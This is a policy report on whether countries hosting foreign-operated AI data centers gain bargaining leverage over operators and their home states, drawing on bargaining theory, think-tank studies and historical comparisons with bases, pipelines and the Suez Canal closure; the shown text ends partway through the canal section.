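# Does Hosting Foreign AI Data Centers Give a Country Leverage? How They Differ from Bases, Pipelines and Canals

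## What host leverage is and what a hosted AI data center consists of

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips used to train AI models and run them for users. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. American companies also run many of the centers elsewhere. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that 18% had American operators, or 48% when weighted by investment.

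Countries that host foreign military bases, pipelines or canals have sometimes used them to bargain. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and strategy magazine, described American-backed data centers in the Middle East as taking over some of the quiet work that bases there once did.

Suppose a country lets an American company build a large AI data center outside its capital. The government finds the land and speeds up the power connection, and the company spends several billion dollars. Three years later, relations sour over, say, a tariff or a war in a neighboring country, while the data center still runs on electricity from the national grid. Can the government use the data center to win concessions?

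In this report, the *host* is the country where the data center stands. The *operator* is the company that runs the computing, whether or not it owns the building or the chips. The *home state* is the country whose law governs the operator and the export of its chips, in most cases the United States. *Hosted AI compute* means the chips and data centers in one country that a company from another country controls.

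Informed opinions on the question seem far apart, but they concern different acts by the host. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states may acquire structural leverage over American decisions, which they could use to apply pressure during a dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make this leverage hard to undo. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions*, an essay on national AI strategies, is concerned with theft. It argues that a host that breaks its agreements and keeps the imported chips is, in ordinary times, committing "strategic suicide". A host might be able to profit from pressure but not from theft.

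### Leverage as a comparison

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening a loss that the other side wants to avoid. A host's leverage depends on three quantities: L, the loss to the operator and its home state if the host carries out its threat; S, the part of that loss they would avoid by switching to their best alternative; and C, the loss the host would bring on itself. The other side would give up at most L − S to keep the host from acting. If C is larger than L − S, carrying out the threat would hurt the host more than the other side.

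*Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE-state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2024) applies a bargaining model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 to multinational companies and governments. Each side has an "outside option", the payoff it gets if there is no deal, written D₁ for the company and D₂ for the government. In the model, they agree on the payoffs X₁ and X₂ that make the product (X₁ − D₁)(X₂ − D₂) as large as possible. If the two sides can transfer money freely between them, each gets its outside option plus half of what the deal adds to the two outside options combined.

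We can apply that rule to the host's threat. If talks fail and the host carries out the threat, the company loses L − S and the host loses C. A settlement avoids both losses, and if the two sides share that benefit equally, the company pays the host half of (L − S − C).

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity, so a three-month stoppage puts about $600 million at risk. The other figures in this example are invented. If the operator can serve two-thirds of its customers from other sites, its net loss falls to $200 million. If the host would forgo $50 million in taxes, electricity sales and other income, the payment comes to $75 million, half the difference between the two losses. If the host would lose $300 million instead, the result is negative, which means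 that the threat gains the host nothing and the company could start making demands of its own.

The formula assumes that everyone believes the host will carry out its threat. This is a strong assumption, because carrying it out costs the host $50 million and brings in nothing directly. A company that doubts the host's resolve may simply wait.

All three quantities can also change. S shrinks as the host's share of the world's compute grows, because customers have less spare capacity to switch to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and think even a single-digit share would be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly take it offline. Leicht estimates that a major oil power of the 2010s controlled around 5% of world production. On his best-case reading of the May 2025 chip deal, the United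 Arab Emirates might reach 5–10% of world compute; he put the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's larger projects at perhaps 2% combined. By that standard, hardly any host could affect the whole compute market, though most could hurt a single company.

C depends on what the host would do without its guest. In GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers*, Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations says that once a country has adopted American AI infrastructure, switching to Chinese alternatives becomes harder, both politically and technically. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, however, treats China as a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. It describes the relationship between the United States and the Gulf states as "asymmetric interdependence", in which the United States relies on the Gulf to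 add computing capacity quickly and the Gulf states rely on the United States for the technology.

L covers two parties, the operator and its home state, whose interests can diverge. On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened American technology companies that build data centers abroad with tariffs or other levies. According to MercoPress' *Trump threatens to penalise tech companies that build data centres* (2026), he named no goal or means of enforcement and admitted that he had not yet raised the idea with his team. But a home state that would rather have the centers at home may not give up much to recover one abroad, even if the operator badly wants it back.

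### Interruption, conditions and capture

A host can do three things to a facility, and they differ in what they cost and what they bring in.

*Interruption* means stopping the facility from working, usually through administrative action, such as a state-owned utility cutting or rationing power or a ministry suspending a permit or water right. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's guide for investors, lists zoning, grid connection, transmission capacity, power pricing and customs treatment among the official decisions on which a center depends. Governments have used such powers against new capacity. Singapore halted new data centers in 2019 and began to allow them again in 2022. Ireland's regulator stopped new grid connections around Dublin in 2021 and lifted the ban in December 2025, on condition that new centers provide enough generation or battery storage of their own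 to match the power they draw. Both bans arose from concerns about energy, not a dispute with another state, and both applied to new centers. Switching off a running center to extract something from its owner would be a much more drastic step.

*Conditions* are terms that a host sets for how a facility operates. They include taxes, rules that keep data inside the country, demands that the operator take a local partner or share know-how, and court orders. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. A host can also decide whom a facility serves. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist. That advice suited Washington, so it was not leverage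 against the home state, but a host could use the same instrument that way.

*Capture* means taking over the facility for the host's own use, either by seizing it outright or by forcing a transfer of ownership. It could gain the host the most, but it would also have the worst consequences. Leicht allows that a host might accept those consequences in one situation, a real confrontation between the United States and China, decided by AI, in which a country holding the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips could change sides.

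A host may have to pay compensation for some of this conduct under investment treaties. At least 2,608 investment agreements are in force, and most of the bilateral ones forbid a state to expropriate a foreign investor without compensation. Revoking a permit can also count as expropriation. In *Bear Creek Mining v. Peru*, a tribunal held that Peru had indirectly expropriated a silver project when, after local protests, it withdrew the decree the project depended on. The usual remedy is money rather than return of the asset, so a treaty raises C but leaves the host able to apply pressure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel earns fees from such disputes and has a reason to emphasize the risk, but the cases it cites are real.

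### The obsolescing bargain

Quinn Emanuel's central claim is that a host has more practical leverage after the money has been invested than while competing for the project. Raymond Vernon made the same claim about mines and oil fields in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and it is known as the *obsolescing bargain*. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, by Eden, Lenway and Schuler, traces how it unfolds.

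At the start, the company has more bargaining power. It can invest in several countries and has capital and skills that the host lacks, so the host offers tax breaks and other favors. Once the company has built, it cannot move its assets, and in Vernon's account they turn into hostages. The host's position also improves over time as local people learn the business and local firms appear that might replace the foreign company. If the project makes more money than anyone expected, the profits going abroad make the original terms look too generous. The government then asks for more, which may begin with higher taxes and end with taking everything.

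The nationalizations of the early 1970s are the standard evidence of host leverage, though even then companies had some defenses. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none. Bhaumik and colleagues cite a later case, the Dabhol power station in India, where local parties tried to renegotiate their contract with the American energy company Enron after it had invested.

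Outside mining and oil, the pattern is much weaker. Eden and colleagues concede that bargains have seldom obsolesced in practice, because companies found ways to stay useful. They kept bringing in new technology that the host wanted, or spread production across several countries so that no single government controlled all of it. In the Mexican car industry, the government was strongest when manufacturers were first seeking access to its market, and the manufacturers gained ground afterwards.

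Kobrin (1987) ran the broadest test, in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power did explain the terms that companies got, but in manufacturing it did not inherently shift to the host over time, as it does in mining and oil. Power might pass to the host where technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to production elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and production was globally integrated, the company lost power very slowly and could even gain it.

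Kobrin measured who won each bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the parent company owned. This is a rough measure, because a 60% stake is close to victory for a company that wanted 66% but close to defeat for one that wanted full ownership. Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, but his main results held when he allowed for this. He also mentions that technology helped oil companies regain some of the power they had lost on land as drilling moved into deep and difficult waters.

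In a data center, the AI chips are a clear example of changing technology and global integration, which on Kobrin's evidence favor the operator. The substation and concrete hall are closer to a mine. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts chips and other IT equipment at about 80% of the capital cost of a current data center, and construction, power and cooling at about 20%. Vernon's logic may therefore hold for only the smaller part of the investment.

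### Specific assets and hold-up

An asset becomes a hostage when it is worth much more where it is than anywhere else. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein defines a specific asset as one that is worth much more inside a particular relationship than outside it. A *site-specific asset* is a type of specific asset that loses much of its value if its owner has to use it in another place. Once one party has paid for such an asset, the other can threaten to walk away and demand part of the difference in value. Economists call this *hold-up*, and Bhaumik and colleagues treat the obsolescing bargain as an instance of it.

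Klein's example is Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies that greatly expanded its plants in 1919 to supply General Motors. Fisher could not easily have sold that output to anyone else, so General Motors first signed a ten-year contract to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus a margin. The contract protected Fisher but also tied General Motors to it. When General Motors asked in 1922 for new body plants next to its own factories, Fisher used this dependence to make General Motors pay half of the new investment. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

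Hold-up can run in either direction, so a host can be exposed to it too. A government that has built a power station and a transmission line for a single foreign customer owns an asset specific to that customer. If the customer leaves, the government needs another buyer for several hundred megawatts.

The usual protection is a long commitment made in advance, and good evidence shows that businesses rely on it. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. In this trade, a power station next to a mine may have no other supplier nearly as cheap. He found that when the parties' investments depended more on each other, they committed themselves for longer at signing and left less to later bargaining.

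The parties Joskow studied, however, were companies and utilities under ordinary contract law. A government can sign a long-term agreement and later change the law that governs it. Spain promised renewable energy producers a fixed tariff for the life of their installations, attracted an estimated €13 billion in foreign investment, and then dismantled the scheme between 2010 and 2014. Investors responded with more than fifty arbitration cases. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, investors have won most of the awards so far, and those with specific commitments about their own plants did better than those who relied on the general law. An operator who expects the host to change its terms would therefore want written promises that name the project.

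### What stands on the site, and who owns it

A host country can hold some parts of an AI data center hostage more easily than others. The bottom layer is the land, the grid connection and the building, including its cooling and transformers. The next layer is the chips and the network that connects them. Above the hardware is the *control software*, which is the programs, accounts and keys an operator uses to start, assign and stop work on its machines remotely. The top layer is the model weights and the data. Weights are the numbers that make up a finished AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

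The host does not face the same owner at every layer. Three arrangements are typical:

| Layer | A foreign hyperscaler builds for itself | A local landlord lets the building | A local company rents computing to a foreign AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, grid connection, building | Foreign company | Local landlord | Local company |
| Chips and network | Foreign company | Foreign tenant | Local company |
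| Control software | Foreign company | Foreign tenant | Local company for the machines, the lab for its own programs |
| Model weights and data | Foreign company and its customers | Foreign tenant and its customers | Foreign lab |

A hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The right-hand column is roughly the position of G42, an Emirati AI company that was to buy Nvidia chips and run them itself under the deal of May 2025. Real projects are more complicated. Quinn Emanuel describes financings in which the project is divided among the landowner, the developer, the operating company and a separate entity that holds the equipment.

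The value to the host of its three actions depends on who owns the data center. Foreigners bear nearly all the loss from an interruption when a hyperscaler owns it, but when the owner is a local landlord, the host also stops some rent that was going to its own citizens and wrecks the business of its own national company. The host also has little hardware left to capture, because a local owner already has it. It still lacks the model weights, which belong to a lab that can refuse to send any more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly point out that the host of a foreign-operated center does not automatically control the models that a company trains there, and that any model running on local machines falls behind unless its provider keeps updating it.

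The operator's nationality also matters legally, because states claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory. An American operator in Malaysia is therefore subject to two governments. Richardson and colleagues see this as a way for Washington to regulate computing that has already moved abroad. They found local operators behind only 11% of the investment in their data, although they could identify no operator for another 36%. Some hosts also offer to give up part of their own authority. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and firms keep data and systems in the Gulf under their own law. A host that signs such an agreement gives up many of the conditions it could have set, before any chips arrive.

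### Training and inference

The loss from an interruption also depends on whether the chips are being used for *training*, the computing that produces an AI model, or *inference*, the computing that runs it for users. Stopping a training run delays a future product, while stopping inference can cut off paying customers within seconds.

Not every host has both training and inference work. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps the sites of the big public cloud companies and sorts countries into a "Compute North", whose chips suit training, a "Compute South", whose chips are better suited to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no public AI cloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count that found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment for training.

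The sources disagree about whether training or inference ties an operator more closely to a location. Brookings says training depends far less on location, because inference works better close to its users. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, calls inference "migratory and price sensitive". Both can be right if inference has to be near its users but can move between countries in the same region. In that case, hosting inference would give a country little leverage if its neighbors also have data centers.

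A hosted AI data center differs from a base, a pipeline or a canal in five ways that affect the host's position. Its chips lose much of their value within years. Its operator runs it from abroad, so the local staff, whom the host can pressure, may not control the machines. Its work may be able to move to another country over a cable, which a ship in a canal cannot do. Its next chips need an export license from the home state, and the host may be in a dispute with that state by then. Finally, someone outside the country might be able to disable the chips, the software or the model permanently, so a government that seized the site could be left with a building and a power supply but no usable machines.

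## Three answers: the leverage is gone, it is brief, or it has moved to the site

These five differences all seem to weaken a host, though perhaps not equally or for the same length of time. The host may have no leverage left. It may have leverage for a few years, or for a few weeks in a crisis. Or its leverage may now come from the land and the power connection instead of the chips.

Each of these answers rests on several linked premises, and hardly anyone defends the full set. Most authors hold only one or two, because they were writing about something else, such as chip theft, national AI strategy or investment law. Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who studies the political economy of AI, supplies premises for all three answers.

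### The leverage is gone

1. Most of a data center's value is in its chips, which lose that value within years.
2. The operator controls the machines from abroad, so a host that seizes them may get nothing it can use.
3. The operator can move much of the work to other countries, so a stoppage costs it little.
4. A host that seizes or stops a center gets no more chips, because the home state licenses their export.
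5. The host would therefore lose more than it could make the other side lose, and nobody needs to believe its threats.

The argument depends mostly on the operator's ability to move the work elsewhere and the home state's control over replacement chips. Remote control protects the operator against capture, but a host can still cut the power to machines that it cannot run. Aging does little for the operator in the first year, when the chips are new. It matters mainly because the host will soon need replacements, which the home state can refuse to supply. If the work could not move, a host could do a lot of damage even if it never received another chip.

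Leicht accepts the premise about resupply. He warns that seizing chips is "strategic suicide" and, more mildly, that a host that goes too far in restricting supply loses its customers and the allies that export chips to it.

He also objects that most countries hold too little compute to matter, a point missing from the chain. He identifies four targets a government might have for its own compute: running particular sensitive applications at home, running all the AI that the economy uses, training specialized models, and training models at the frontier. A country would have a surplus to export, and become an "AI oil state", only if it had more compute than these targets require. Most of the national plans he looked at in mid-2025 aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. That is between a twentieth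 and a quarter of the two million he thought the United Arab Emirates might reach through 2026, and he could not match the plans to any of the four targets.

He sets the bar for an oil state at 5% of world supply, a rough analogy with oil producers rather than a measured threshold. He allows that the right figure for compute might be higher, because compute sellers have no equivalent of OPEC to coordinate them, or lower, because there are no stockpiles to soften a cut in supply. The bar also applies to power over the whole market, not over a single company.

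Leicht was also writing mainly about countries that buy chips and run them themselves, not about hosts of foreign-run centers.

Evidence for the premise about movable work comes from *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper that models trade in computing services among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can wipe out the advantage of cheap electricity. Lokshin concludes that a lack of credibility, including unstable rules and power contracts that buyers don't trust, holds back most would-be exporters.

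An operator's ability to move limits what a host can charge in the long run. Once the host's demands exceed its cost advantage plus the expense of moving, the operator does better elsewhere. A host that threatens one operator also loses credibility with the next. But an operator that has to leave next month needs an empty building with power, and a country with similar production costs may not have one.

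In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an episode about export controls, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that users can connect to AI chips from anywhere. He was worried about Chinese companies using chips in third countries, but the same fact lets an operator serve its customers from another country if it has chips there.

### The leverage is brief

1. Nobody can store computing. An hour of lost machine time is gone, and users have no reserve to draw on.
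2. A large data center takes about two years to build even in the fastest countries, so an operator without spare machines cannot quickly replace one.
3. A stoppage therefore hurts most at the start, before the operator has rearranged its work.
4. At some moments, such as a military crisis or a close race between AI developers, even a short loss could be very expensive.
5. The host therefore has leverage while the chips are valuable and the work is stuck, even if it has none later.

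"Brief" here can mean either the few years in which a set of chips is worth fighting over or the few days or weeks an operator needs to get around a stoppage.

Leicht considers the objection that the leverage is brief because chips break and go out of date. He replies that "a few years are a long time", especially when nobody has stockpiles. A host with a lot of compute today might use it to get better terms on its next chips and keep building, which would make its leverage last. But the host would be pressing the same home state that supplies those chips. The tactic seems more likely to work for a host whose goodwill the home state wants to keep than for one in an open dispute, and Leicht names no country that has used it.

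Suppose a stoppage costs an operator $50 million in the first week, and the operator moves a fifth of the original work elsewhere each week after that. Its weekly losses fall from $50 million to $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, for a total of $150 million. After five weeks, continuing the stoppage gives the host nothing more. These figures are invented, but losses would shrink in a similar way wherever work can move gradually. The host therefore has to state its demand before the stoppage or very soon after it begins, because its leverage will be gone if it negotiates for months. An operator that expects a stoppage can shorten this period further by paying for spare capacity in advance.

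The premise that nobody can store computing holds for inference but needs a qualification for training, because a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country and keep indefinitely. The owner still cannot store the machine time needed to run that model or train the next one.

Leicht points out that a country can store gas before winter but cannot store AI output, so a cutoff would leave its government almost no time to respond. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point. Both are describing the danger to countries that import AI from a provider who might cut them off. A provider faces a similar danger if the host country cuts power to its data center, but so does the host if its own banks and ministries use the center. A stoppage would then hurt both sides at once, and the host would gain only if foreigners depended on the center more than its own people did.

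A host can disguise a deliberate stoppage. Leicht lists "energy shortages", double bookings and necessary repairs as excuses that a large seller of compute could use to restrict supply and raise prices. Using an excuse does less damage to the host, because the host has not openly broken any agreement. But excuses are less useful for bargaining with a particular company. If the operator believes that a transformer really failed, it won't know that the host wants something. If an official explains the demand, the operator will know that the failure was an excuse. A private hint might work, but the host would have to rely on the operator to keep quiet.

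The most dramatic case is Leicht's scenario of a host that changes sides in a conflict between the United States and China, which he calls a "nuclear measure". This requires the chips to keep working after the host takes them, which is more plausible where a local company such as G42 runs the machines than where a foreign operator could lock them from abroad. A host of a foreign-run center could more simply switch off the power and declare itself neutral. That would not require working chips, because it would take capacity away from one side without giving any to the other.

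In such a crisis, though, the home state might respond with sanctions or force, so the host could also lose more. No such conflict has happened, and Leicht presents the scenario as a possibility without estimating its likelihood. Brookings gives some support to the idea that even a short loss of access could matter. It considers frontier AI centers abroad unusual because a single facility holds so much value and because losing access could so quickly become a strategic disadvantage.

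### The leverage has moved to the site

1. Chips come and go, but the land, the building, the grid connection and the host's legal authority stay.
2. Sites with a large power supply are scarce and slow to create.
3. An operator therefore wants to fill the same site with new chips several times.
4. The host controls the power, permits and taxes on which the site depends.
5. The host can therefore bargain again at each refresh, and its leverage can outlast any one set of chips.

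Whoever controls a data center's building and power equipment can keep its chips from earning anything, even though the building and equipment account for only about a fifth of the center's cost. The host's leverage is better measured by how much an operator would lose while it looked for another site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost more than $500 million for a 100-megawatt center in the United States.

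Leicht ends up close to this view. He argues that most countries hold too little compute, but suggests that an AI oil state's lasting advantage may be its ability to take delivery of chips and get them running. Slow permits, weak grids and public opposition might leave Western democracies with plenty of chips and nowhere to plug them in. He expected the Emirates to be able to play this role and thought Saudi Arabia might. He ruled out the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have high energy prices and more regulatory barriers.

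The law firm Quinn Emanuel contrasts a software business, which can move its staff or workloads, with a data center campus, which depends on one grid connection and one water system. The firm adds that lenders to data centers often assume ten to twenty years of stable taxes and power, and that a canceled permit can destroy the value of their collateral. A host's threat therefore puts lenders' money at risk as well as the operator's. However, a hyperscaler cannot move its campus but may be able to move its workloads, leaving the campus half empty.

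*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that compute cannot move freely, because any new location must have enough power, cooling and reliability and a short enough delay to users. These constraints do limit where an operator can go, but their effects vary by workload, and listing them does not show how long a move would take.

#### What Brookings and Carnegie add

Brookings illustrates its warning about structural leverage with Taiwan, because the world has come to depend on the advanced chip factories concentrated there. Brookings thinks AI data centers are unlikely to become that concentrated. But if training clusters that are slow and expensive to rebuild gathered in a few foreign countries, the United States might take on new commitments to defend them. The host would then receive protection without threatening anybody. This is not strictly leverage, but a government in a dangerous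 region might prefer it to any payment it could extract.

The Brookings paper opens a nine-month research project and is meant to set out questions. Its warning about leverage is therefore a hypothesis. The paper supports it by citing the cost of relocation but does not test it on a case. It adds that the risk will vary with who operates a center, what work the center does and how closely the host's aims match Washington's.

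Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue in their Carnegie study that a government can more easily set conditions for a company that has sunk capital in the country than for one that serves it from another continent. This comparison shows that a host is better placed than a country with no data centers, but not that it has more bargaining power than the operator.

Their comparison with OPEC is bolder but imperfect. An OPEC member that pumps less oil still owns what stays in the ground, whereas computing time that a host withholds is lost for good. There is also no bloc of compute hosts.

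The study also gives reasons the United States might need host countries. AI data centers will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, but by one estimate it added only the equivalent of about 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. Opposition to new centers is growing in several states, and privacy laws abroad will require some computing work to stay in the customer's country. The Gulf cannot fill the gap alone. Its states generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Their ties to China and exposure to war also make them risky hosts.

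Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore recommend spreading new centers among democratic allies, using Canadian hydropower, Australian sun and northern Europe's cool climate. They note that such a network would be more resilient than one with a single point of failure. It would also give each host less of the leverage that makes hosting attractive to governments, because an operator with more allied sites can save more of its work when one government interferes.

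#### Interdependence in the Gulf

CSIS considers Saudi Arabia and the Emirates increasingly indispensable to the growth of AI, because they have cheap energy and accommodating rules while American grids are struggling. This American dependence is one side of what CSIS calls "asymmetric interdependence." Unlike oil, compute has no single place that a government can capture. It depends on chips, software, energy and data centers, each of which can become a chokepoint. CSIS concludes that nobody can easily impose an embargo like those oil producers once imposed, but that limited and conditional pressure remains possible.

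CSIS describes pressure running from Washington to the Gulf, though it fears that Washington loses some influence over rules and standards when its technology goes abroad. G42 gave up its Chinese technology after American pressure, and when the United States approved chip exports to G42 and the Saudi company Humain in late 2025, it imposed strict security and reporting requirements. This is weak evidence for host leverage, although the Gulf states were still trying to obtain the chips at that point and had few running centers to threaten.

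#### American towns and foreign governments

Some of the clearest bargaining over sites is happening inside the United States. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) describes how local opposition has led technology companies to promise to take fewer public subsidies and pay communities more. On November 20, 2026, President Trump encouraged communities to demand such payments instead of blocking the centers. A town cannot restrict chip exports or change sides in a war, so its bargaining power comes almost entirely from the site, and it has most of that power before construction, while it can still refuse.

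At the same press conference, Trump threatened the tax on foreign data centers. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed center in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow. If Washington stops a project before it starts, the would-be host never gets a site to bargain with. A tax on existing centers would make staying abroad less profitable and so lower the most an operator would pay a host to be left alone. Local opposition in the United States has the opposite effect because it makes a working foreign site harder to replace, and nobody can yet say which effect would be larger.

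### Trading a site for access to AI

A host might do better to bargain before a center exists. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that produces a podcast, Leicht recommended a trade he calls "compute-for-access". A country offers an AI company a site the company can use quickly, and in return the company promises to sell its best models there on the same terms as in the United States. If Washington later wants to restrict foreign sales, the company lobbies for an exception to protect its contracts and machines abroad, which gives the host influence over the U.S. government.

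*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a 2026 forum post, proposes the same exchange and adds that foreign data centers would strengthen AI companies in disputes with their own government. It treats hosting as insufficient, and also recommends that countries invest in the AI companies and build a relationship with China as a fallback, so that a threat to walk away is believable.

According to Leicht, speed makes the offer attractive. A big data center normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, and he thinks a country that could supply a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. This conflicts with the obsolescing bargain, in which the host is weakest before the company has built. Both can hold if the host obtains a promise at the start and later uses its power over the site to make the company keep it. Even then, the company can only lobby its government,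 which makes the final decision.

The record so far is poor. Leicht says the Emirates could not ask for much, because it was already difficult to persuade Washington to export the chips at all. A project in Norway had the beginnings of such a deal, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over the construction. Britain tried to include data centers in a technology agreement with the American government. Washington then brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI backed away from its part of the project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. These cases led Leicht to prefer deals with companies to those with governments, but the Norwegian and British projects show that companies can change their minds too.

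His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Washington had just used export controls against Anthropic's Fable model and that AI companies would be powerless if the government decided to cut foreigners off. Leicht replied that nobody, including American customers, had access to Fable at that point, so foreigners had not been treated worse. His proposal was insurance against a milder case, in which Washington lets American businesses use a model but not foreign ones. For the most sensitive models, he thought shared security standards would matter more than hosting. In his summary of the interview, Reed (2026) accepts that the United States would have more leverage than even a country with something scarce to offer.

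### When hosting makes the host dependent

Some authors think the host depends more on the foreign company or its government than they depend on the host. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses this to argue for exporting American technology. It expects the country that leads in deploying compute around the world to have critical leverage over the rules for using it (CNAS 2025). On that view, an American data center in another country extends American influence there.

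Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) takes the smaller countries' perspective and considers some dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable. It advises them to specialize in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, pool sovereignty with other countries or use AI from several sources. Using several sources directly affects leverage, because a host with another supplier loses less when it quarrels with the first.

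Some people in the most ambitious host countries also have doubts. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips*, an Emirati writer calls the UAE's plan to become the region's supplier of compute the country's most ambitious bet and "the one most likely to fail".

The most developed argument draws on the history of oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies now selling "sovereign" AI systems to governments with the American and British oil companies in the Middle East before nationalization. The oil companies obtained exclusive rights to land through concession agreements, and their control over territory limited the authority of the governments that had signed. Yew and colleagues suspect that governments buying sovereign AI may be making themselves vulnerable in similar ways.

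They also point out where the comparison fails. An oil company needed something under the host's soil, while an AI company presents itself as bringing the valuable thing with it, which makes the modern host look weaker. But the oil-producing states were also dependent in the period that Yew and colleagues study, and they later took control, so early dependence does not settle who will be stronger in twenty years. The oil states benefited from having oil fields that could not be moved. To gain similar control, an AI host would need its electricity and sites to be nearly as hard to replace.

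Legal authority does not settle whether a host has leverage either. Richardson and colleagues note that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data center without gaining control of its machines or data. A host may have the legal right to give an order that only an engineer in another country can carry out.

How much the host uses AI also affects its leverage. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to the forum post on middle powers, wide adoption is a source of strength because cutting off a large market costs AI companies money. But a country whose hospitals and offices rely on those companies also loses more if they leave, so adoption could help or hurt the host, depending on which side finds a replacement first.

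### Where the answers part

A host could have brief leverage over the chips but lasting leverage over the site. It could also have lasting leverage over a landlord but none over Washington. Which of these is closest to the truth depends on five factual questions. The first concerns older infrastructure, because that is the standard of comparison. If hosts of bases and pipelines won concessions even when their guests could leave, then being able to move computing work elsewhere would not by itself deprive an AI host of leverage.

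| Question | If the leverage is gone | If it is brief | If it has moved to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fixed were bases, pipelines and canals? | They could not move, and hosts could bargain only for that reason | Owners could get around a host, but only after a costly delay | Owners kept returning to the same places because the alternatives were poor |
| How long does the value last? | The chips are worth too little by the time a dispute begins | The chips are worth fighting over for a few years | The powered site stays valuable through several generations of chips |
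| Can the work move? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Only in part, or only after some weeks | It can move for a while, but few places have enough spare power to keep it |
| What does remote disablement prevent? | Capture, and the host gains too little from interruption to try it | Capture, but not the loss in the first weeks of a stoppage | Capture of the chips, but not control of power and permits |
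| Who controls resupply? | The home state, which refuses a host that interferes | The home state, but its refusal hurts only once the present chips are old | The home state, but it wants the site enough to keep sending chips |

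## How fixed bases, pipelines and canals really were

When the Suez Canal closed for eight years, when Russia built gas pipelines around Ukraine, and when American forces left an air base in Uzbekistan, the users of the original installations found other ways to do most of the same work. This took them anywhere from a few months to more than twenty years. These cases cast doubt on the usual assumption in comparisons with data centers, that a canal, a pipeline or a base gave its host lasting leverage because nobody could move it.

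### The closure of the Suez Canal

Egypt closed the Suez Canal on June 5, 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War. The war ended with Israeli troops on one bank and Egyptian troops on the other, and the canal stayed shut for exactly eight years. The closure is better evidence of how users cope without a canal than of how a host bargains with one, because Egypt was not keeping it shut to win concessions.

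*Review of maritime transport, 1971* (1973), a report by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, says that nearly 14% of the world's seaborne cargo had gone through the canal in 1966, most of it oil heading north from the Persian Gulf. Ships now had to go around Africa, and the voyage between Abadan in Iran and London grew from 6,500 to 11,300 nautical miles. Because each voyage took longer, the same trade needed more ships. A Norwegian index of tanker freight rates rose from 49 in May 1967 to 191 in September, then fell to 107 in December. It averaged 104 in 1968, compared with 62 in 1966. Fuel oil supplies suffered in some European countries, but not badly enough to require rationing.

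Shipowners also ordered much bigger tankers. The old canal could take a fully loaded tanker of up to about 60,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity). UNCTAD reports that it was cheaper to bring Gulf oil to Europe around Africa in a 250,000-ton tanker than through the canal in a 75,000-ton one. By the early 1970s about 130 tankers of the 200,000-ton class were in service, most of them ordered after the closure. About 60% of the world's tanker fleet had become too large for the canal. The closure sped up a shift to larger ships that owners had begun after a brief closure in 1956. MarineLink (1999) dates the first tanker of more than 200,000 tons to 1966.

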